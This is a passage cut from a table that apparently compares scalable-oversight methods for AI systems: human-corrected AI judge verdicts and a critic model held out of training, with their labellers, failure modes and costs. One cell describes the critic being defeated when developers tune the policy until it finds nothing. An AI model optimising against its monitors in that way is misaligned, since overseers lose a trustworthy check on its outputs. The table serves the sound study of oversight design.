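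| AI verdicts with a human correction | People on a random sample, an AI on the rest | Nothing, because the estimate only measures quality | The correction goes out of date as the policy changes | Less than 1 cent per AI verdict, plus at least half the usual human labels if the judge is no better than the policy |
| Critic kept out of training | People who have read its findings | Nothing directly | Developers revise the policy until the critic finds nothing | Less than 1 cent for a short answer, up to about $300 for a long agent transcript, plus human review |
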